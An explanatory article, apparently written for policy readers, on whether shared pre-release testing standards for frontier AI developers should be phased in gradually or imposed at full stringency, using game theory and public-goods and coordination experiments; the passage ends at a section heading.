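# Phasing in shared safety standards for AI developers: gradual or full stringency from the start

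## What is a shared safety standard, and what does phasing one in mean?

A shared safety standard is one set of safety requirements that applies to several competing AI developers, either because they agreed to it or because a law binds them. It might cover security measures, published risk assessments, or a period of testing before a new model goes on sale. It matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whoever sets the standard can apply the final requirements from the first day or phase them in, starting with lighter requirements and tightening them later. The choice matters because a standard does little good if developers drop it after a year. Nobody appears to have tested the two approaches on AI developers themselves, so the evidence comes from laboratory games, mathematical models, the history of other industries and the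 short record of AI rules.

Stringency is how much a developer must do to meet the standard. A stringency schedule is the level of stringency required at each point in time. A phase-in is a schedule that starts below the final level and rises to it, either on fixed dates or when models reach some defined ability. Full stringency from the start means the final level applies from day one.

Suppose four developers of similar strength must hold each new model for testing before release. With full stringency from the start, each holds every model for 30 days. With a phase-in, each holds its first model for 5 days, its second for 10, and so on up to 30 days for the sixth and all later models. The 30-day figure has some basis in policy, since a US executive order of June 2026 sought voluntary access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind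 Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*. If everyone complies, each developer's first six models get 180 days of testing under full stringency and 105 under the phase-in. The phase-in can make up this 75-day difference only through better compliance.

Sustained compliance means meeting the standard in every period, including after it has reached its final level. A developer that holds its first five models for the required 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 days before release, but releases the sixth after only 12, has complied five times out of six without ever meeting the final level the schedule was meant to reach.

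### What can be phased

A standard's coverage, legal force and penalties can change over time, as well as its level. The rule might bind the two largest developers first and the other two a year later. Developers might begin by volunteering, with a law later compelling them. Penalties might also start late, so that a 30-day hold is mandatory from January but nobody can be fined until the following January. This looks like full stringency on paper, but for the first year a developer that ignores the hold loses little beyond its reputation.

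Real proposals mix these. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body to which frontier developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them would become a condition of entering the US market, and start-ups and academic systems would stay exempt, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. His plan mainly phases in legal force, whereas the four-developer example phases in the level of the standard and keeps the obligation constant. He also wants the body's role to be "ratcheted up" as risks grow, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, by contrast, wants a federal agency able to block releases from "Day 1", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A person can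 consistently favour a gradual level and immediate penalties, or the reverse, so the question "gradual or immediate?" is incomplete without saying what is being phased in.

### Wanting a standard and breaking it anyway

A developer can sincerely want all four companies to test for 30 days and still release its own model early, because safety is partly a public good. People can benefit from a public good whether or not they paid for it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company pays for its own safety measures while much of the benefit goes to others. If three developers test carefully and the fourth doesn't, the fourth still shares in the lower risk of a disaster and also gets a month's head start. Benefiting from others' compliance without complying oneself is called free-riding.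 Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that safety doesn't fit the definition of a public good perfectly, because some safety research also makes models more capable, which gives a developer a private reason to do it and perhaps to keep the results to itself.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how cuts to testing can spread. If one company cuts testing to move faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. The argument requires at least a moderate advantage to being first, and the three researchers, then at OpenAI, acknowledge that this advantage may not exist. They argue that drug companies, which value speed just as much, don't all race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe drugs expensive for the firms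 that sell them.

Whether it makes sense for a developer to comply depends on four payoffs and on how much it trusts the others to comply. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better. In the first table, complying is best if all the others comply. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and this version a stag hunt.

| One developer's choice | All three others comply | At least one other breaks the standard |
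|---|---|---|
| Holds its model for 30 days | 4 | 0 |
| Releases early | 3 | 2 |

In the second table, cheating pays whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

| One developer's choice | All three others comply | At least one other breaks the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its model for 30 days | 3 | 0 |
| Releases early | 4 | 1 |

In both tables, a developer is better off when all four comply than when all four release early, but the tables differ in what stops developers from complying. Askell and colleagues treat complying as rational when its expected payoff is higher than that of cheating, given how likely the other side is to cooperate. In the first table, if p is the chance that all three others comply, the condition is 4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which holds when p is above two thirds. If the three decide independently, the developer must think each one about 87% likely to comply.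 In the second table, releasing early is worth one point more in either column, so complying is not rational even if the developer is certain that the others will comply.

In the first table, reliable news that the others are complying is enough to make a developer comply, but in the second, the payoffs have to change. A penalty of 2 points for early release would be enough, since holding the model would then be better in both columns. A penalty would also help in the first table, where a fine of 1 point lowers the trust required from two thirds to one third. Askell and colleagues write that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not always true. Which table better describes AI developers depends largely on how much a lead is worth to them.

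The tables are simplified, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. Compliance comes in degrees, and a developer may fall short without meaning to. It may also be unclear whether anyone has broken the agreement, for example if a model sits on a server for 30 days while two engineers run a few tests and the developer counts it as tested. Askell and colleagues also point out that repeated interaction usually makes cooperation easier than a single encounter, because players can build trust early and retaliate later.

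### The games behind the evidence

Much of the evidence on phasing comes from experiments in which small groups play for money. A public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma with more players and a choice of how much to contribute. Each player earns more by keeping money, but the group earns most if everyone contributes. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) uses a version with four players, like the testing example. Each receives 20 tokens, and a player who contributes g tokens earns 20 − g, plus 0.4 times the group's total contribution. Everyone ends with 20 if nobody contributes, and with 32 if everyone contributes everything. But a lone free rider among three full contributors ends with 44 and leaves each of them with 24, while a lone full contributor among three free riders ends with 8.

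In a threshold public goods game, the group benefits only if total contributions reach a set target. An example would be four developers funding a joint testing laboratory that cannot open below a certain budget. A member has a good reason to pay if its money would bring the total up to the target, but not if it expects the others to reach the target anyway or to fall far short of it.

In a weakest-link game, the group's result depends on its least contributing member. Blomquist and colleagues compare one form of the AI safety problem to disease control, where an outbreak in any one place can reach everyone. If the least tested model determines the danger, three developers who hold their models for 30 days of testing gain nothing from the last 25 days when a fourth holds its model for only 5. Nobody profits by undercutting the others, but effort above the minimum is wasted. Everyone holding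 for 5 days can therefore be as stable as everyone holding for 30, and a group stuck at 5 days needs a way to move up together.

### Why contributions usually fall

In repeated public goods games, people tend to contribute a moderate amount at first and then less and less. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) ran ten rounds with 140 students, reshuffling the groups of four each round, and contributions fell in all six sessions. The decline can't be fully explained by people slowly learning that free-riding pays. Fischbacher and Gächter note that in an earlier experiment by James Andreoni, cooperation resumed when the game restarted, and people would not have unlearned this over a short break.

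A better explanation begins with conditional cooperation, which means contributing only as long as you see others contributing or expect them to. In 2001 Fischbacher and colleagues asked 44 students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. Half were conditional cooperators, and about 30% gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. In the 2009 experiment, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% gave nothing regardless.

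Conditional cooperators are enough to cause the decline on their own, because most of them don't fully match what others give. In the 2001 data, only four of the 22 matched exactly, and just 11.9% of all the conditional cooperators' stated contributions were above the group average they were responding to. Fischbacher and Gächter found that this partial matching makes contributions fall even in a group with no free riders. For example, if everyone gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, a group that starts at 10 tokens each is down to about 1.3 by the tenth round.

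Cooperation also depends on whether players know when the game will end. In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024) gave players five tokens a round in fixed groups of four. When players knew that the game would end after 11 rounds, average contributions fell from about 2.5 tokens to 0.5. When a die roll after each round gave the game a one-in-six chance of stopping, the average in round 11 was still about 2.7. That last figure is uncertain because only three of the 15 groups were left by then, though those groups had not contributed noticeably more in the early rounds. Two earlier studies that Anderson and colleagues review found no significant difference between the two stopping rules over the whole game, but contributions commonly collapse near a known end. When the end is unknown, even selfish players can have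 a reason to cooperate, since cheating now may lead others to stop contributing later. Similarly, a developer has more reason to comply with a shared standard if it expects to release many more models than if it believes the race will soon be over.

These curves don't predict how AI companies would behave, because the players were mostly strangers making small anonymous decisions, with no contracts, inspectors or fines. But the mechanism plausibly carries over: people who are willing to cooperate watch what others do, so a small shortfall in cooperation can lead to a larger one.

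### Two intuitions about the first step

The case for starting small goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues retell his example in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*. Two people would each give a large sum to the Red Cross, but only if the other does too. Schelling's solution is for them to take turns giving small amounts, so that neither ever risks more than the latest instalment. A 5-day hold works the same way. If a rival cheats, the honest developer has lost days rather than a month. If all four keep to 5 days, each has some evidence that the others will keep to 10.

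Suppose a 5-day hold shrinks every payoff in the tables to a sixth of its value. In the coordination game, the required trust is still two thirds, so a suspicious developer has no more reason to comply than before. But a developer that misplaces its trust loses only a third of a point instead of 2, so developers can find out who is reliable while risking much less. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer still gains by cheating, though less, and the small step helps only if developers care about what their rivals will do later.

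The argument for starting at full stringency is that a weaker start wastes time. Developers release models after 5 days of testing even though everyone agrees that 30 is the right number, and someone can ask to postpone each planned increase. Blomquist and colleagues favour a graduated approach that builds momentum, though they mostly have in mind national rules growing into international ones. But they also warn that adding safety measures after deployment will probably be far harder. The laboratory decline can also count against starting low, because if goodwill is highest in the early rounds, a phase-in uses it up on the easiest requirements.

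A pledge that binds everyone can also remove the fear of being exploited. Kurzban and colleagues describe experiments by Chen and Komorita in which players made pledges before contributing. Pledges and contributions reached up to 73% of players' money when a pledge bound the whole group to the same amount, but were around 36% when it bound only the person who made it. A 30-day rule enforced on all four developers resembles the group-wide pledge, so they would have less need to test one another's trustworthiness with small steps. A 30-day promise without enforcement is closer to the individual pledge.

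Whether a phase-in is worthwhile depends on how much compliance it preserves. Over the first six models, a full start produces more testing than even a perfectly obeyed phase-in if developers complete more than 58% of the testing days the full standard requires. After that, the comparison depends on who still complies. If the full-start group complied fully for six models and then stopped testing, a phased group that still held each model for 30 days would overtake it in total testing days with the ninth model.

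## Does raising the requirement in steps help a group reach a high standard?

In a coordination game, a small first step means members lose less if their trust is misplaced, but it doesn't reduce how much trust they need. Starting low can therefore help only if early successes make people more confident about the harder rounds. This seems to have happened in one experiment. In another, raising the requirement on a fixed timetable did no better than starting at the full requirement, but raising it only after the group succeeded did much better.

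### Three routes to the same requirement

In the most direct test, *One Step at a Time* (2020), Ye, Zheng and colleagues put 256 people into groups of four for 12 periods. In each period, every player received 20 points and chose to give the group either a required number of points, called the stake, or nothing. If all four gave, each got back twice the stake. If anyone gave nothing, those who had given lost their stake. The players could not talk to one another, and after each period they learned only whether all four had given, not how many had. They knew the current stake, but not the future ones or the number of periods.

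Three schedules had 18 groups each, and all three reached the same stake in period 7.

| Schedule | Stake in periods 1 to 6 | Stake in periods 7 to 12 | Groups in which all four gave in period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full start | 14 throughout | 14 | 3 of 18 (16.7%) |
| Sudden jump | 2 throughout | 14 | 6 of 18 (33.3%) |
| Gradual | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 14 | 11 of 18 (61.1%) |

In two of the 18 sessions, the top stake was 12 instead of 14. The remaining ten groups also started at the full stake but received a larger show-up fee, so the researchers could check whether players gave more simply because they had more money.

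Groups on the gradual schedule did better than groups that started at the full requirement, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p < 0.01). Their advantage over groups that faced a sudden jump is less certain (p = 0.06), with a difference of five groups in the last period. Even on the gradual schedule, seven of 18 groups were failing at the end.

Starting low also reduced how much a group could gain early on. Over the first six periods, a gradual group that never failed would gain 42 points per member, against 84 for a full-start group that never failed. A full-start group would have to succeed in more than three of those six periods to gain more than the gradual group, and the threshold would be higher if its members also lost their stakes when it failed.

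There are two reasons to be cautious about the result. Asher, Nikolov and Ye (2015) registered the experiment under the same title five years after it began, and the registry entry already contains the main findings, so it can't show that they chose their hypotheses and outcome measures in advance. The sums were also tiny. Players earned about 3 US dollars on average, and a stake of 14 points was worth roughly 5 cents.

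### The odds a player needs

At a stake of 14, a player who gives ends the period with 34 points if the other three also give, and with 6 if any of them doesn't. A player who holds back keeps 20 either way. If p is the chance that all three others give, then giving pays on average when

34p + 6(1 − p) ≥ 20,

which means that p must be at least one half. If the others decide independently, each of them must be about 79% likely to give, because 0.794 cubed is about 0.5.

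At a stake of 2 the three outcomes are 22, 18 and 20, and the required chance is again one half. A player who gives either gains or loses the stake s, so the condition (20 + s)p + (20 − s)(1 − p) ≥ 20 reduces to p ≥ 1/2 for any stake. If players care only about average earnings, the schedule can therefore work only by changing how likely each player thinks the others are to give.

Caution about larger stakes can't explain the gap in period 12, when everyone faced the same top stake and the schedules differed only in what players had experienced earlier. It could explain why people give more readily at low stakes, since cautious people may want better odds before risking 14 points than before risking 2.

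### Why a sudden jump loses much of the gain

Ye and colleagues explain their results with a belief-based learning model. Players start with an estimate of how likely the others are to give, revise it after seeing whether the group succeeded, and give when they think the others are likely enough to give too.

Suppose each of four players thinks that any other player is 94% likely to be willing to give at a stake of 2, and that this likelihood falls by 6 percentage points with every 2-point increase, to 58% at a stake of 14. If the group starts at the full stake of 14, each player thinks the chance that all three others will give is 0.58 cubed, or about 20%. Nobody gives, which seems to confirm everyone's pessimism.

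On the gradual schedule, the same players estimate about an 83% chance of success at a stake of 2, so all four give. Each now knows that the other three were willing to give 2. Each thinks that 88 of every 94 people willing to give 2 would also give 4, so the estimated chance that all three others will do so is (88/94)³, or about 82%. The same reasoning applies at each later step, and the estimate is still about 74% at the last one, from 12 to 14, so all four players give throughout.

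On the sudden-jump schedule, the group also succeeds at a stake of 2, six times in all, but the players learn only that the others will risk 2 points. The estimated chance that all three others will give at 14 is 58/94 cubed, or about 23%, hardly better than with no experience. The four players are the same in all three cases, and they would all have given at 14 if they had trusted one another. Real players differ in how much they trust others, which may be why some groups succeeded on every schedule and some failed.

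Habit alone doesn't seem to explain the difference between the groups. Someone who has given six times may carry on, but people in the sudden-jump groups had just as many low-stake periods in which to form the habit, and their groups still did worse. Ye and colleagues also report evidence for the belief model.

If developers learn about one another in the same way, the size of each increase matters as much as the low start. Holding six models for 5 days each would show that rivals can put up with a 5-day delay, but would provide little evidence about whether they'd accept 30 days. Raising the delay through 10, 15, 20 and 25 days would give everyone more relevant evidence. However, Asher and colleagues recommend the method for situations where communication and feedback are absent or limited. Developers can talk, sign contracts and invite inspectors, so they may have quicker ways to gain the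 same confidence.

### What happens to trust in a new group

After the 12 periods, Ye and colleagues shuffled everyone into new groups of four for eight more. People who had come through the gradual schedule were 12.2 percentage points more likely to give when they joined their new groups, so they had apparently become more optimistic about strangers as well as their old partners. They stopped giving when it wasn't rewarded. Most of their new partners had come through other schedules, and if one person in a group didn't give, the other three's contributions were wasted.

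This suggests that members of a successful agreement might trust a newcomer at first, but not for long. If three developers have worked up to a 30-day hold and a fourth joins, their goodwill may last for a release or two, after which the newcomer's own record will matter more. Letting the newcomer start at 5 days would make joining easier, but in a weakest-link situation it would waste the other three's extra testing. They might do better to start the newcomer at 30 days, if the group can keep to that level after the newcomer joins.

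### Growing the group slowly

In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Weber tested whether a group can add members in this way. He used a weakest-link game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and the lowest pick limits what everyone can earn. Each player earns 90 cents if all pick 7 and 30 cents if all pick 1. Anyone who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 loses 30 cents.

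If the others will pick either 7 or 1, picking 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that they all pick 7, as in the experiment with stakes. Someone in a pair therefore needs to be at least 50% confident that the other person will pick 7, while someone in a group of 12 whose members decide independently needs to be about 94% confident in each of the other 11. In earlier experiments that Weber reviews, 86% of pairs had a lowest pick of 7 by the fifth period, while the lowest pick was 1 in all seven groups of 14 to 16 people.

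Weber started with pairs and grew them to 12 members over 22 periods, almost always adding one person at a time on a schedule everyone knew. In nine sessions, newcomers had seen the group's lowest pick in every earlier period, and the existing members knew this. In three others, newcomers waited in another room and joined without knowing the group's history. He also ran five control groups that started with 12 members.

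The lowest pick fell to 1 in all five control groups, and in all three groups with uninformed newcomers by the time they had eight members. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three were still at 7 when they reached 12 members, three were at 1 and three were in between. When Weber treated each session as a single observation, the informed groups' advantage was only suggestive, with p-values of about 0.1 against the control groups and 0.07 against the uninformed ones. Still, none of the comparable large groups in earlier experiments had come close to staying at 7.

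Most drops in the lowest pick, 24 of 34, came when the group got bigger. In one session the members seem to have learned to expect a one-point drop with each arrival, and several lowered their own picks in advance. The same could happen among developers if each new signatory to an agreement won a small concession, because members would then start preparing for the next concession.

An agreement could follow the more successful sessions by starting with two developers, letting candidates see their compliance record, and admitting the others one at a time. But people waiting to join the laboratory game could not affect the starting pair's earnings, whereas developers outside an agreement keep releasing models. Two companies that hold every model for 30 days remain exposed to whatever the other two release, and may lose customers to them in the meantime.

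Groups can also grow without anyone planning it. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), players could leave their groups or merge with others in a weakest-link game where larger groups had an economic advantage. Large, well-coordinated groups came to prevail in most communities. They formed around small groups whose members made the maximum effort and trusted one another not to panic at an occasional dip in effort, and players who had doubts at first were eventually persuaded. This voluntary growth depended on the benefits of size, so an AI agreement would need to offer something that improves as more members join, perhaps a shared testing laboratory, to attract them in the same way.

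### Raising the target only after success

Weber also describes a follow-up in which four players acted as managers and decided how fast their groups should grow. All four went too fast at first, and the lowest pick fell. Two started again more slowly and ended with 12-member groups that held at 6 and 7. Weber suggests that waiting until a group meets certain conditions may work better than following a rigid timetable.

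Kamijo, Ozono and Shimizu (2015), in *A mechanism overcoming coordination failure based on gradualism and endogeneity*, applied a similar idea to the level of the target. They had 208 students in Japan play a weakest-link game in fixed groups of four for 20 periods. In each period, students started with 60 points and chose an effort level in multiples of 10, from 0 up to a cap. Each student earned the 60 points, minus their own effort, plus twice the lowest effort in the group. If all four chose 60, each earned 120, but a student who chose 60 while someone else chose 0 earned nothing. The students knew from the start how the cap would change, and after each period they saw only the group's lowest effort.

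Each of the four rules for the cap had 13 groups.

| Rule for the cap | Average lowest effort in period 20 | Groups with everyone at 60 in period 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 throughout | 20.0 | 1 |
| Rises by 10 each period until it reaches 60, whatever the group does | 17.7 | 2 |
| Rises by 10 only after all four players reach the cap | 33.8 | 7 |
| Rises in the same way, but drops to the group's lowest effort after a failure | 40.8 | 8 |

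From period 6 on, when every group could have reached 60, effort was significantly higher under the two rules that depended on success. Effort did not differ significantly between automatic steps and a constant cap of 60. With so few groups, no difference in the final period alone was statistically significant. Kamijo and colleagues conclude that gradual steps don't always work by themselves, and they keep that conclusion in the journal version, *Overcoming coordination failure using a mechanism based on gradualism and endogeneity*.

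The rules affected players' choices before they had any experience to learn from. In period 1, all three stepped schedules offered the same choice between 0 and 10. All four members chose 10 in 23 of the 26 groups whose progress depended on success, but in only six of the 13 groups with automatic steps. If the cap won't rise until everyone meets it, a member who holds back takes away the whole group's chance of larger gains later. Everyone therefore has an extra reason to choose 10, and knows that the others have it too. About two thirds of the groups that coordinated fully in period 1 later reached 60 together, and none of the other groups did.

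It isn't clear why automatic steps helped in one experiment and not in the other, and Kamijo and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation. Their players could choose intermediate amounts and knew about future increases, while players in Ye and colleagues' experiment faced an all-or-nothing choice and learned each new stake only when it arrived. Kamijo and colleagues also wonder whether smaller steps, such as 2.5 points, would have worked better. They might have, but smaller steps take longer to reach the full requirement. At 2.5 points per period, a group would need 24 periods to reach 60, and the experiment lasted only 20.

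A success-based rule for AI developers might extend the hold from 5 days to 10 only after all four had completed the 5 days. Each would then know that the others had met the current requirement before facing a harder one, which a fixed schedule can't guarantee. But one developer could keep the standard low for everyone, by accident or on purpose. In the experiment, four of the 13 groups under each success-based rule finished with a lowest effort of 0, even though no player had anything to gain from keeping the cap down. A developer that preferred a 5-day hold could keep it in place by occasionally failing to complete it.

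Lowering the target after a failure is even harder to copy. Under that rule, groups that failed met the cap in the next period in 31 of 33 cases, compared with 7 of 90 when the cap rose after success but never fell. Part of the difference arose because the lowered cap was easier to meet. If a player gave nothing, the next cap was zero, which the group met automatically. Kamijo and colleagues also caution that many of these cases come from the same groups, so the counts are not firm statistical evidence. If a safety standard worked this way and dropped from 30 days of testing to 12 because one company released its model after 12, that might restore agreement among developers, but every model would get 18 fewer days of testing.

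### Nobody in these games gains by cheating

All of these are coordination games. For example, in the one with effort caps, a player who chooses 0 while the others choose 60 gets 60 points instead of 120. The main obstacle is doubt about what the others will do, and a record of small successes can reduce it.

AI developers may instead be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by releasing early even if every rival waits. Seeing the others comply perfectly for a year would then only make a developer more confident that it would gain by releasing early.

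## Do small first steps still work when members gain by cheating?

When members gain by cheating, a small first step can limit what an honest member loses and expose a dishonest one early. But it can't by itself make a self-interested member comply once the standard reaches its final level. In experiments, starting small helped in some games and wasted time in others, and in one experiment a large, sudden change in incentives worked better than a gradual one.

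### Finding out who is unreliable

Schelling's two donors protect themselves by never risking more than one instalment. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), the economist Joel Watson applied a similar idea to a model of a long-term partnership in which neither partner knows how trustworthy the other is. The partners jointly choose how much is at stake, and each then decides whether to cooperate or betray the other. Watson found an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that neither partner gains by abandoning alone, in which the stakes start low. Only this equilibrium passed a strict test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate. In a follow-up, *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), he found that the most efficient equilibria generally start small too. Trustworthy and untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate however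 pessimistic they were at first.

A small first step can overcome such pessimism. Suppose a developer thinks there is only a 10% chance that its rival is reliable. It would gain 20 points from a lasting agreement with a reliable rival and lose 10 if an unreliable one cheated at the full level. If they start at the full level, the developer expects to gain 0.1 × 20 and lose 0.9 × 10, a net loss of 7 points, so it refuses. If the first step is a tenth of the size, it loses only 1 point if cheated. Its expected loss falls to 0.9, while its expected gain is still close to 2, or somewhat less because the early steps earn less. A more suspicious developer could ask for an even smaller first step.

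In arms control, countries usually start with a few issues and add more, according to a research-grant summary on Grantome, a database of grants. They rarely make one huge agreement quickly, because it would be disastrous for a country that followed through while the other cheated.

The calculation assumes that an unreliable rival cheats at the first step, but the rival might prefer to wait until it can gain more by cheating. If the stakes are about to double, a rival that values next year's gains at 80% of this year's can get 1.6 times as much by waiting. If they are about to grow by only 10%, it gets 0.88 times as much, though it may also gain something by complying in the meantime. A steep phase-in therefore gives an unreliable rival a reason to comply until the standard becomes expensive to meet.

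### When the stakes stop growing

Suppose everyone already knows that all the developers are self-interested. In each period, a developer earns 3 points if everyone complies, 5 if it cheats while the others comply, and 1 if nobody complies. After any breach, nobody complies again. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to next period's points, so that at δ = 0.5 a point next period is worth half a point now. A developer has a lower δ if it is impatient or expects the race to end soon.

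A developer that always complies gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). One that cheats now gets 5, followed by 1 in every later period. Complying is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

If all the payoffs grow by 50% each period, the effect is the same as raising the weight on the future from δ to 1.5δ. The condition becomes 1.5δ ≥ 1/2, or δ ≥ 1/3. Less patient developers will now comply, because cheating brings a gain at today's small stakes but loses cooperation at tomorrow's larger ones.

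But a testing requirement can't grow forever. Once the hold stops growing at 30 days, the stakes are constant and the required weight rises back to one half.

| Weight on the next period (δ) | Constant stakes | Stakes grow 50% each period forever | Stakes grow, then level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Compliance fails | Compliance fails | Compliance fails |
| 0.4 | Compliance fails | Compliance holds | Compliance fails at the final level, if not before |
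| 0.6 | Compliance holds | Compliance holds | Compliance holds |

A developer with a weight of 0.4 cheats at the final level. It gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 points in every later period, but those later losses are together worth only 1.33 points today.

Expecting failure at the final step can also undermine compliance at the earlier ones. If developers all foresee that compliance will collapse at 30 days, they have no future cooperation to protect during the 25-day period, so they might as well cheat then. That removes the reason to comply at 20 days, and so on back to the first step. If developers don't look that far ahead, they may comply at every step except the final one. In that case, perfect early compliance would be weak evidence that the final standard will last.

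In this model, a phase-in can sustain the final level only if a full start could sustain it too. Starting low might still allow time to change the payoffs, for example if a law imposes penalties before the last increase. The model also assumes that the burdens and benefits of the standard grow in proportion. If a developer still gained 2 points by cheating at 30 days but lost only 1 point per period once the others stopped complying, the required weight would rise to two thirds. That could happen if the last few days of testing delay a release as much as the earlier ones but find fewer problems.

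### Passing a cheap test

People in experiments often cooperate even when they could earn more by cheating. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested whether starting small makes better use of this willingness. In each of 20 rounds, 110 students at the University of Wisconsin were paired with new partners and played a prisoner's dilemma twice, for 1,100 two-period games in all.

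In each period, a player could take x points or give the partner 3x points. If both gave, each earned 3x, and if both took, each earned x. A player who took while the partner gave earned 4x and left the partner with nothing. The values of x in the two periods always added up to 10, but a computer varied the split.

| Share of the stakes in period 2 | Players who cooperated in period 1 | Players who cooperated in period 2 | Average earnings per pair |
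|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Andreoni and Samuelson estimate that pairs earn the most when the second-period stakes are one and a half to two times the first. But the best split earned only 1.5 points more than equal stakes, in a game where a pair could earn between 20 and 60 points. Putting nearly everything in the second period was worse than splitting the stakes equally, because although many more people cooperated in the first period, when little was at stake, very few did in the second.

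Cooperation in the first period seldom lasted. Both players cooperated in period 1 in 232 of the games that had something at stake in both periods. In period 2, both cooperated again in only 26 of these games, and both cheated in 127.

Andreoni and Samuelson explain this with a model in which people differ in how much they like to cooperate and can't see one another's preferences. Someone who plans to cheat in period 2 may cooperate in period 1 so that their partner will trust them. The larger the second stake is compared with the first, the more they gain by doing so. After both had cooperated, players rarely betrayed their partner when the first stake was larger, but often did when the second was. Making the first step smaller therefore gets more people to take it, but taking it is then weaker evidence of what they will do later.

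Players cooperated less as they gained experience. In the last ten rounds, 35% of choices in the first period were cooperative and only 11% in the second, although a moderate rise in stakes still did best. Each pair played only two periods, so a player who cheated in the second had no future cooperation with that partner to lose. Andreoni and Samuelson suspect that starting small may have a larger effect in longer games, but they didn't test this.

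### When caution wastes time

Going slowly also has a drawback if most people would have been trustworthy from the start. Watson's later paper with Xiameng Hua, *Starting small in project choice* (2022), includes a one-sided version of the problem, in which one party chooses the size of each project and the other decides whether to betray them. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) reports experiments on a similar relationship with no fixed end. A sender chooses how much to trust a receiver, who then returns the trust or defaults. If the sender doesn't trust at all, they earn 24 points and the receiver earns 15. The other payoffs in the basic version were as follows, with the sender's first.

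| Level of trust | Receiver returns it | Receiver defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 32 and 22 | 20 and 42 |
| Medium | 44 and 36 | 12 and 72 |
| High | 56 and 42 | 0 and 80 |

A sender risks only 4 points by trying low trust, compared with 24 for high trust. But if the receiver is reliable, the pair earns 62 fewer points from one period of low trust and one of medium trust than from two periods of high trust.

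Kartal and colleagues compared this gradual game with one in which the sender could choose only high trust or none. They ran four pairs of experiments, varying the sender's payoffs and how likely the receiver was to be reliable. In the gradual games, senders most commonly began with low trust and raised it as long as the receiver returned it. The gradual option raised total earnings in only one of the four comparisons. In that one, some receivers were computer players that always defaulted, and trusting paid the sender relatively little. Many senders therefore refused to trust at all if they had to start high. In the other three, most senders were willing to start high, and the gradual option either made no difference to total earnings or reduced them.

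However, total earnings are a poor measure for a safety standard because they count the cheater's profit as a benefit. When a receiver defaults on high trust, the pair earns 80 points, compared with 39 if the sender had never trusted. A regulator would not count a developer's profit from an untested release in the same way, so starting too high may do more harm with a safety standard than it did in this experiment.

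Still, the comparison suggests that the case for an easy first step depends on what developers would do without one. If all four would accept a 30-day hold immediately, starting at 5 days mainly means less testing. If two would refuse to join at 30 days, the lower start may be the only way to get an agreement.

Starting small also makes less sense when the relationship will end soon. Kartal and colleagues point out that with each period, less future cooperation remains to protect, so there is generally less reason to raise the stakes. They cite an experiment by Brown and others in which successful relationships between employers and workers had high wages and high effort from the beginning. Developers that expect only a few more important releases may be in a similar position.

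### Steps that nobody can take back

Small steps may work better if people can see one another's steps and can't reverse them. Kurzban and colleagues tested this in a public goods game with groups of five. Each player received 50 tokens per round, and every token a player contributed paid each member a third of a token. Contributing a token therefore cost the player a net two thirds of a token but earned the group one and two thirds.

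Each round lasted 90 seconds, and players could change their contributions one token at a time. Everyone could see all five members' current contributions. In half of the ten groups, players could raise their contributions but not lower them. In the other half they could do both, so only the amount at the end of the round was binding. Contributions dropped over the ten rounds in the groups that could lower them, but stayed fairly stable in the others. However, the average contribution over the whole game did not differ significantly between the two sets of groups.

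A second experiment, with 100 students, showed players only the highest or only the lowest contribution in their group. The most promising version showed the lowest and forbade players from reducing their contributions. In three of the five groups that played this version, contributions reached 60% to 100% of players' tokens in the later rounds. Players in these groups usually stayed about one token above the lowest contribution, so nobody risked much and the group kept moving up. In the other two groups, contributions fell below 10%. One player in a failed group gave nothing in seven of the ten rounds and explained that this was the dominant strategy, meaning that it earns a player more whatever the others do. Because players saw only the lowest contribution, one player like this was enough to discourage everyone else.

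With only five groups, it's hard to say how often the method would work. But the experiment shows that people can raise their contributions step by step, even when each step costs them money, as long as everyone's contributions are visible and irreversible. When players could reverse their contributions, some put in large amounts early in the round and withdrew them in the last few seconds.

A developer can't undo days it has already spent testing, though it can still withdraw a promise to test its next model. A 30-day hold might therefore work a little like a round of this game if all four developers had models ready at the same time. Each could hold back its model one day at a time for as long as its rivals did the same. If one released its model on day 6, the others could follow on day 7, and the cheater would gain only about a day. The honest developers would lose little, but the public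 would get four models with a week of testing or less.

### Raising the group's target

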